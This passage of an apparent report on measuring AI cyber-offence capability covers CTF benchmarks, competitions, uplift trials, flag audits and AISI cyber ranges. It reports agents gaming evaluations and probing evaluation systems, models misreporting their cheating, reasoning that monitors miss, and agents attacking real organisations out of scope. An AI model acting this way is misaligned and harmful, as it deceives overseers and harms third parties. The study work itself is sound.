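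The KAIST team tried to measure the effect of memory by telling two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the assignment and to rely only on their own reasoning. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The drop suggests that memorised solutions had helped, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general security knowledge, which would lower the score even if they had memorised no solutions.

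Web search had a larger effect, raising D-CIPHER's success rate on the old benchmark from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 successes across 540 combinations of model and task. The logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution, which could explain the whole gain of 62 if most of them worked. Web search is a normal part of a live competition, where no solution is available yet, but on an old benchmark it can let a model look up the answer instead of solving the task.

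These percentages come from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, although the paper came out in May 2026. They do not describe the best models of late 2026, such as those Kovacs reported had beaten AISI's hardest network. The two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, had up to three attempts per task at about $3 per attempt, and running out of money was one of the most common causes of failure. The gap between old and new tasks is the more useful result, although its size could also differ for newer models.

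### Competitions in 2026

The easier events changed quickly. At the annual contest of BSides San Francisco, a security conference, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, according to the consultancy Include Security. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had fully automated the work. An Include Security employee who came fifth playing alone in 2025 estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th.

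That employee entered in 2026 with a $100-a-month Claude subscription, which was enough to solve almost every challenge but not to reach the top ten. Speed decides ties, so the leading teams gained their places by running more agents on better hardware, and their ranks had come to depend partly on elicitation budget.

In April 2026, Include Security judged that AI still could not independently solve most challenges at harder competitions such as hxp and DEF CON, although agents could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges by December 2025.

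Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, offers a direct test against strong players. In July 2026, KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum entered an agent they had built together in the final as a guest. ZDNet Korea reported that it ranked 18th in the general division, where 20 human teams had qualified, and second in the junior division, which had 20 players under 19 (김, 2026, *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*). The event had drawn 3,333 entrants from 88 countries, so 18th place in the final may be more impressive than a top-7% finish in an open qualifier, although the agent, as a guest, did not have to qualify.

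김 reported that the agent was seventh on the first day, so it lost ground during the event, as GPT-5 had at ASIS. Its opponents were apparently using AI too. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that how teams combined several AI models decided who won. The agent's 18th place may therefore be a ranking of an agent working alone against people who had agents of their own.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition of November 2025, which had 36 challenges. Across the whole field, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times as fast, but the best of them solved 32 challenges, while a human-only team solved all 36.

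That result is weaker evidence of human superiority than it appears. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams competed. The human-only group had eight times as many teams, so it was more likely to include an exceptional one. The 3.2-fold difference is also hard to interpret, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or more committed.

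Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark had at least one designated agent account. These accounts won only 4.6% of all points, but people may also have used AI through their own accounts. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from two in 2024. The challenges and entrants had also changed, so Hack The Box does not attribute the rise to AI.

#### Who is on a team?

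A leaderboard place can represent one person or dozens. A joint Brazilian team of roughly 73 people finished 28th of 686 in the May 2026 qualifier for DEF CON's contest, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). Blue Water, which won the DEF CON final in August, drew its members from six teams, including the winners of Codegate. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on Blue Water, says official play lasted about 16 hours over three days, but teams could also work through the nights.

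An agent's result against a competition team doesn't show how it compares with a typical security professional, because Blue Water is a large group of specialists and a team near the bottom may be a single student. The fairest comparison would give an agent and individuals of known experience the same tasks and the same number of working hours.

#### How organisers have responded

Some organisers have banned AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* prohibits everything from autonomous agents to code completion, on the grounds that optimising agents has become a better strategy than learning. UMassCTF created a separate "Old Fashioned" division after autonomous agents began solving its easy and medium challenges. The DEF CON qualifier asked teams to declare an AI policy and allowed AI use as long as people led the work.

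Bans on AI tools are hard to enforce, so a "human-only" scoreboard may include some AI-assisted results. STAR·PWN prohibits entrants that are fully or mainly autonomous but allows other AI tools, partly because its organizers think a ban on those tools would be impossible to police reliably. AI Village's *HalCTF* at DEF CON was only for autonomous agents, so its results can be used to compare agents with each other but not with people.

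Other organisers have changed the challenges to make them harder for models. At an on-site final in Singapore in April 2026, 50 people had six hours to solve five challenges that the organisers had tried to make hard for models such as Claude Opus and Mythos, according to *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026). This keeps a contest interesting for people, but if organisers select challenges because models fail them, a model's rank will understate its ability on ordinary security tasks.

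### A model's success and the help it gives a person

Competitions test agents or teams, but many safety decisions depend on how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker. Researchers call this help uplift:

uplift = success rate of people with AI − success rate of people without it

The formula doesn't include the model's own success rate. If people already complete a task 90% of the time, even a perfect model can add only 10 percentage points. A model that could solve a hard task by itself may add nothing if its user doesn't know what to ask, misapplies the answers or runs into refusals. Someone may also learn enough from a model to finish a task that the model can't finish alone.

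RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial commissioned by AISI to measure how much AI models help people with cybersecurity challenges (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, eight hours to work on the challenges. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

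The challenges formed three complete attack chains. The estimated uplift in chain completion was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

The novices' 18-point gain was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to distinguish a substantial benefit from none. If half the participants were novices, each group of novices had about 39 people, and the 95% margin of error on the gain could be around 22 points. On the harder chains, AI access was not enough to get these participants to the end, but the trial can't show whether AI helped them get closer.

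Refusals also reduced the help people received. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code agents using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave them simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. In one case, a model built on progress that another model had left on the target, so at least one time and cost figure is probably too low.

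The later study used newer models and let them run commands themselves instead of advising a person in a chat window. RAND did not test the 2025 models as agents or give trial participants the 4.6 models as chatbots, so the studies can't show how much each change contributed. Both probably mattered. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice, carry it out and report back what went wrong, and a novice can fail at any of those steps.

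Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is an inference, since the follow-up had no novice participants, but it is reasonable because the researchers contributed so little. When an agent does nearly all the work, its success rate is a good estimate of what an unskilled user could achieve with it, provided the user can get access and the model doesn't refuse.

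The evidence is less clear on who gains most from working with AI. RAND estimated larger gains for novices than for technical participants, but the difference could be due to chance. IT Brief New Zealand reports the opposite for NeuroGrid, with large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. RAND's comparison is more trustworthy because it assigned AI access at random, but it tested chatbots, while NeuroGrid's teams used agents. A randomised trial that gave agents to both novices and experts would address the question directly.

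## Audits of how the flags were obtained

An agent's success rate measures its skill only if its flags come from attacks that worked. Standard scoring also counts flags that the agent read in a file the test's designers left exposed, remembered from training, found on the web or guessed. Since late 2025, three groups have reviewed agents' trajectories to see how they got their flags. Milner and colleagues found evidence of an executed attack behind 73% of the flags in their study. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and AISI found attempted cheating in 8–14% of runs on its cyber tasks. The figures differ mainly because each group counted something different.

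### How CTF-ABACUS labels an attempt

Milner and colleagues built the CTF-ABACUS method for their August 2026 audit. They ran six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, the small benchmark CTFTiny and a Hack The Box collection. The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 flags.

The method turns each log into a single time-ordered list of steps, each consisting of a command and its output. An AI judge then labels every step with its phase in a penetration test, such as gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting them. The judge also labels the specific technique, which it picks from standard catalogues of attack methods.

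The verdict then depends on the order of three events: when the flag first appeared, when the agent submitted it, and when the agent first genuinely exploited the target. A program reads the first two from the log, but the judge has to infer the third.

| What the trajectory contains | Label |
|---|---|
| The flag came from the target, after an exploit | Genuine solve |
| The flag came from the target, with no exploit before it | Undemonstrated exploit |
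| The flag came from an outside source, such as a website | Looked up |
| The flag appeared only in the agent's own reasoning | Agent reasoning |

An attempt is a genuine solve if, for example, the agent breaks through a login page and then reads the flag. An agent that finds the flag by listing the files in a folder has not demonstrated the exploit. When a flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, people reviewed the attempt to decide whether the agent had worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

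Two judge models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, independently labelled all the attempts. They were given only the actions and outputs, which makes it harder for a judge to favour models from its own family. The main results use Claude's labels.

### Where the 1,056 flags came from

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
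| Worked out in the agent's reasoning, as people confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the test environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Some of these counts are calculated from the study's percentages and totals. Exposed flags outnumber remembered and looked-up flags by almost nine to one, so in this study careless test design was a much bigger problem than memorised or published solutions.

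The share of flags obtained through a verified attack ranged from 62% to 87% across the four benchmarks. It was lower on Cybench and InterCode-CTF and higher on CTFTiny and the Hack The Box set.

Counting only verified attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These seem to be percentage points, because the 286 flags recovered without an executed attack are about 21% of the 1,388 attempts, which fits that range, but 27% of all recovered flags, which does not. The 1,388 attempts exclude 47 that Milner and colleagues could not evaluate. If so, a model that scored 75% under the usual rule would score around 55%. Scores fell by an average of 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. They fell less on Cybench than on InterCode-CTF, although a slightly smaller share of Cybench flags passed, because the models recovered so few Cybench flags.

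#### Why the rankings moved

The models' ranking also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box set.

The change in ranking is weak evidence that some models rely on shortcuts more than others. Every model's score fell by a similar amount, and differences between models explained less of the variation in the corrections than would be expected by chance. Differences between benchmarks explained about 17 times as much. The models probably changed places because their scores were so close that a difference of a few points in the correction was enough to reverse two of them. Evaluators comparing leading models should be wary of small gaps on any of these benchmarks.

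#### The same challenge, solved in different ways

Evaluators cannot simply delete the faulty challenges, because many challenges have both verified and unverified solutions. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had both kinds, 46% had only verified solutions and 13% had only unverified ones. Even if flags that an agent worked out in its reasoning count as legitimate, a third of the challenges still have both kinds.

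Only five challenges, including Cybench's 25-hour task, exposed the flag to all six models. In most of the other faulty challenges, one agent came across the exposed flag while another missed it and carried out the attack. Deleting every challenge with an unverified solution would remove many that test hacking skill for at least some models.

Milner and colleagues also looked for a quicker test than reading the whole trajectory. They built a detector that searched for keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of flags obtained through a real attack, so it was useless for telling the two apart. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one attempt and an accidental discovery in another, depending on what the agent had already done.

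### Where the method could err

The biggest risk is that the judges wrongly infer when, or whether, an exploit took place. They had no reference solutions, so they relied on how deeply the agent had engaged with the target. On an easy task, this can make a correct solution look like a shortcut. Milner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that people cannot always resolve it either. InterCode-CTF has many general-skills tasks whose designers may have wanted the agent only to read the flag, so part of the 29.8-point correction may be unfair to the agents.

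To check the judges, security researchers reassessed 92 attempts without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts of undemonstrated exploit. If the researchers were right about every disagreement and the same error rates apply to the full set, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves and 20 of the 151 exposed flags were misclassified. Correcting these would lower the verified share from 73% to about 70%, which hardly changes the conclusion. However, the percentages imply that the sample included only 15 or 30 undemonstrated exploits, with agreement on 13 or 26 respectively, so the true rate of agreement for that group could be as low as 60–70%.

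The strict rule also counts 115 flags as unverified because the agent worked them out without running anything. Decoding a message by reasoning alone still shows capability, so the fairer measure of what a model can do is the share of this study's flags backed by either an executed attack or a confirmed derivation, which is 84%.

The audit can also miss help from training data. Like Palisade's memory test on InterCode-CTF, it cannot detect when a model remembers only the method for solving a challenge and not the flag itself, so the nine remembered flags are weak evidence of how much training data helped overall.

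### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI published its review in late November 2025. It searched old logs for what Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call evaluation cheating, which occurs when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it. They divide it into two categories:

- **Solution contamination:** the model gets hold of information that improperly reveals the answer, for example from a website or a file left in the test environment. It happens during the test, so it can affect a task that is newer than the model's training data.
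- **Grader gaming:** the model satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the intended task.

The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that a shortcut spoils the measurement either way and also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so three AI reviewers examined each one. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the reviewers received the full transcript, a list of known forms of cheating with examples, and the intended solution. Each gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case.

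| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Logs with a successful solution due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |

The Cybench figure comes from four cases in which agents found a flag or a published walkthrough online. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved o3, and CAISI found no other model that succeeded this way. The 0.3% is an average that includes many models that never did this, so GPT-5's own rate must have been higher. CAISI's logs included the 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so web searches probably did not inflate the US institute's Cybench scores from that year.

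CVE-Bench has no flags. Its scoring system checks for a particular effect on a server, which the agent is supposed to cause by exploiting a specific known flaw. In some tasks that effect was a crash, and several models caused it by overloading the server instead. This version had only 15 tasks, and more than one model found the same loopholes, which explains how the rate could reach 4.8%. Flags are harder to fake, and although all 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it on at least one task, none guessed right.

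#### Did the models break a rule?

In many of these runs the models broke no stated rule, because CAISI had not told them that they couldn't look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. Its rule for CVE-Bench was so broad that it seemed to forbid legitimate research. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the center rewrote both sets of instructions and limited internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It kept some access because agents mostly used the internet to install tools, and some consulted ordinary documentation.

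The same document reports that CAISI's reviewers also mistook legitimate CTF solutions for shortcuts, because designers hide flags in so many ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Milner and colleagues could test how many of the unverified Cybench flags in CTF-ABACUS were false alarms by giving their judges the benchmark's own solution scripts.

### AISI's study of attempted cheating

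AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating more narrowly than CAISI does. The model must act outside the task's scope or break the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI counted both successful and failed attempts, and it had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

AISI put the rates in a chart, and two news reports give the numbers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* agree on all five:

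| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web reports 475 runs per model, which would fit five attempts at each of the 95 challenges in AISI's narrow suite. Each percentage also corresponds to a whole number of runs, from 67 for GPT-5.4 down to 37 for Mythos Preview. That difference is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

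Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI found these cases with an AI monitor that read each trajectory, including the model's reasoning where AISI had access to it. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had found. The monitor still misses some cheating, so the rates are lower limits.

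#### What the models said about it

Asking the models what they had done was a poor substitute for monitoring. Their answers did not consistently disclose the action, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often the answers acknowledged the action but described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding, which is plausible given CAISI's experience with its own unclear rules.

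The models' written reasoning often failed to reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action. Some models' reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating before they took it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many of these cases, so an evaluator also needs the record of actions.

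#### Are AISI's published scores affected?

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those evaluations.

This is reasonable assurance but not proof, because AISI cannot report cheating that nobody noticed. AISI does not say how much of each transcript its staff read, and CAISI found complete manual review impractical for its own logs. If the 475 runs did cover the narrow suite, and if all 37 of Mythos Preview's cheating runs had produced a flag that reviewers wrongly accepted, its overall success rate would have been roughly 7.8 points too high. That error would be large, but far too small to account for the rise in scores since 2023. The expert tier is more sensitive to missed cheating because it has only about 105 runs. Undetected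 cheating in five of them would be enough to reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

### Why the three sets of figures differ

| Audit | What it counts | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milner and colleagues | Flags with no executed attack in the trajectory | Recovered flags | 27%, or 16% after allowing for confirmed derivations |
| CAISI | Successful solutions due to cheating | All logs | At least 0.3% on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench |
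| AISI | Attempted cheating, successful or not | All runs | 7.8–14.1%, depending on the model |

Much of the gap between the first two rows disappears when both rates count the same events out of the same total. Milner and colleagues found eight looked-up flags in 1,388 attempts, or about 0.6%. That is close to CAISI's 0.3% for the same behaviour on Cybench, although the models and most of the tasks were different. Both results suggest that agents rarely succeed by looking up the answer when an evaluator runs a standard benchmark. It can happen far more often with a different set-up, as CTFusion found when it gave agents a web search tool.

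AISI's higher rates are compatible with this because most attempts at cheating fail. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. An agent may search online for a solution, find none, and then solve the task properly. AISI would include that run in its cheating rate, CAISI would not, and CTF-ABACUS would classify it as a genuine solve.

Exposed flags account for most of the rest. On Cybench, 31% of the flags that models recovered in Milner and colleagues' study lacked adequate support, and the typical model recovered 36% of flags, so roughly 11% of attempts ended with an unsupported flag. CAISI's figure is about 35 times smaller. The standards of proof differed, since CAISI counted a case only when people had confirmed the shortcut, while CTF-ABACUS withholds credit until it finds an exploit. The environments also seem to have differed, since no model solved the 25-hour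 task in the US institute's December 2024 tests. However, CAISI also once found a Cybench flag exposed in a configuration file that agents could read.

Readers therefore can't correct another evaluator's score by subtracting 27%, or any other fixed amount. The size of the error depends on how carefully the evaluator built the environment, so an audit of one set-up reveals little about another. A score is best compared with an audit of the same runs, but most published CTF results don't include one.

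### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation went beyond the test environment. They combined several security flaws to get from the company's research systems into those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test's solutions. An ordinary score would have wrongly counted these as successes, although the break-in took more hacking skill than many CTF challenges require.

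AISI had its own incident within days of publishing its cheating study. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system on which agents were attacking a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

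AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents what they could use the internet for, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within scope. That mistake resembles the earlier misconfigured task, but it does not fully explain why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

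OpenAI (2026) describes an incident that Irregular reported to it on 29 July. In CTF-style tests, Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests too. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its internet access controls, started monitoring runs in progress, and changed how it designs tests. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default for simulated networks.

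Under the new limits, an agent may score lower than the same model would if a real attacker were using it, since an attacker can download any tool and read any manual. The effect on AISI's CTF scores should be small, because AISI says it already had detailed network controls on its other evaluations. Results on simulated networks from before and after the pause are harder to compare.

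## Cyber ranges: from single challenges to whole networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. To finish one, an agent has to link many steps into a complete attack, whereas a CTF challenge tests a single skill. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range. In November, two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Some models with similar CTF scores have had very different results on ranges, so a high CTF score doesn't reliably predict what a model could do to a whole network.

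### Why AISI built ranges

AISI's early cyber tests used public CTF challenges that it had adapted for AI agents. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced systems, and that they barely represented the monitoring a defender would use. AISI began to build its own networks, with various operating systems and more realistic layouts.

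Even an expert-level CTF has the same limitation. An attack on an organisation can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks. What an attacker finds in one step determines what they can try next, and an agent gets no flag after each step to confirm that it is on the right path.

AISI's first two ranges differ in size and subject:

- **The Last Ones** simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely.
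- **Cooling Tower** simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment. It has seven steps.

In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and AISI has left a route for it to find. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, although the abstract of its research paper says 14.

AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the agent gets a signal when it completes the whole attack but not for partial progress. Most recent models had up to 100 million tokens per run, twice the limit in AISI's expert CTF tests.

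### Results on the first two ranges

| Model | Token limit | The Last Ones: average steps | The Last Ones: complete runs | Cooling Tower: complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 | – |
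| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed can make a model seem closer to finishing than it is, because the later steps take longer. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps would therefore average about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22. Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average, 16, which would take an expert well under half of the 14 hours.

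The averages also obscure how much the runs varied. If Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three runs and averaged 22 over ten, its seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Its advantage came mostly from the three complete runs, which matter most to an attacker who needs to take over the whole network.

The later checkpoint had six completions and the earlier one three, but the difference could be chance, since each had only ten runs. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is further evidence that it was stronger. The best models of February 2026 had averaged fewer than two of that range's seven steps. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint had failed in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

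By July 2026, The Last Ones was close to saturated. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation.

### More tokens, more steps

AISI's paper on the two ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. The person running the agent needed no special skill for this, only the money for a longer run.

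Opus 4.6's published averages give a rough idea of the slope. It gained about 6.2 steps from a tenfold increase, which is 3.3 doublings, or about 1.9 steps per doubling:

average steps ≈ 9.8 + 1.9 × log₂(budget / 10 million)

AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If the trend on this range continued, Opus 4.6 would need more than 900 million tokens, roughly nine times that budget, to average the 22 steps that Mythos Preview reached within the normal limit. A run of that length would cost nearly $800.

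AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, but the trend can't be extrapolated very far. Steps differ in difficulty, and an agent that can't get past one will stop there however many tokens it has. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The upper part of the curve is also based on less evidence. In AISI's April chart, three of the models had 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, and the two oldest models never had more than 10 million. The finding that progress continues to 100 million tokens therefore applies to recent models. This fits AISI's CTF experiment with Irregular, in which newer models gained more from large budgets.

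### Do CTF scores predict range results?

Across large differences in ability, the two kinds of test agree. GPT-4o was weak on both, and the first two models to finish The Last Ones also had the highest scores on AISI's expert CTF tier. A more demanding check is to compare models whose CTF scores were close:

| Models | Results on single challenges | Results on ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (first checkpoint) | Both about 70% on AISI's expert tier | The Last Ones: both 3 of 10 |
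| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | Similar on AISI's 70-task subset | The Last Ones: GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar on AISI's 70-task subset | The Last Ones: DeepSeek fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular's network attacks: 100% and 94%; vulnerability research and exploitation: 100% and 85% | Zero Energy: Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, Sol in none |

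CTF scores predicted the range results well in the first comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that GPT-5.5's results showed the recent gains were not limited to one model family. The models in the other three pairs were much further apart on the range than on single challenges.

Easy CTFs no longer separate strong models. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview scored about 85% on apprentice tasks, broadly comparable to GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. That score gave no reason to expect that Mythos Preview would be the first to finish The Last Ones range. The expert tier was more informative, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well ahead of GPT-5.4, which had not finished the range.

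The same explanation doesn't work as well for GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 even on the hardest tier, with both small and large token budgets. The remaining possibilities are that GLM-5.2 lacked a skill needed for one step, or that it couldn't sustain a plan over such a long attack. AISI says it can't tell which from the range results. AISI also considers the range comparison weaker evidence than the CTF comparison, because it has many CTF tasks and only a few ranges.

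#### How small differences grow

As on CyScenarioBench, small failure rates add up over a long attack, and this can separate two models with nearly equal CTF scores. For a 32-step attack with one try at each step, the chances would be:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would finish the range nearly four times as often as one that succeeds 95% of the time, though the two would score almost the same on single challenges. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the ability to notice and correct mistakes matters more, and short challenges give a model fewer chances to show it.

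Irregular had seen signs of this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its deployment safeguards. It found that the model's performance fell when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period, and that the model had clear limitations against hardened targets. Sol's scores on CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, Irregular's tests of multi-stage operations and real systems, were less than half of Astra's. Those scores were a much better indication of the coming difference on Zero Energy than the single-challenge results were.

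### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

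Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and follows many standard defensive practices. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a way in, so the agent had to find weaknesses that the designers had tried to avoid. The earlier ranges, like ordinary CTFs, had a known solution because their designers had put it there.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
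|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Many headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also criticises coverage that compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. That comparison doesn't show how quickly a human attacker could have broken in, because building a network and breaking into it are different tasks.

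AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research during the runs, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. They had no internet access, so unlike agents with access on earlier ranges, they couldn't download missing tools or look up documentation.

The range was saturated the first time AISI used it, so the success rates can't separate the two Astra models, although GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much. Sol's failures do not establish a firm limit, because AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

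#### Caveats

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The results therefore describe the models' ability, whereas a member of the public using the released version would face refusals and monitoring. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to approved security users.

A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is good evidence that the Astra models can move through a fairly well-secured network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. Sol probably had the same advantage, in which case the error does not explain why the Astra models did so much better.

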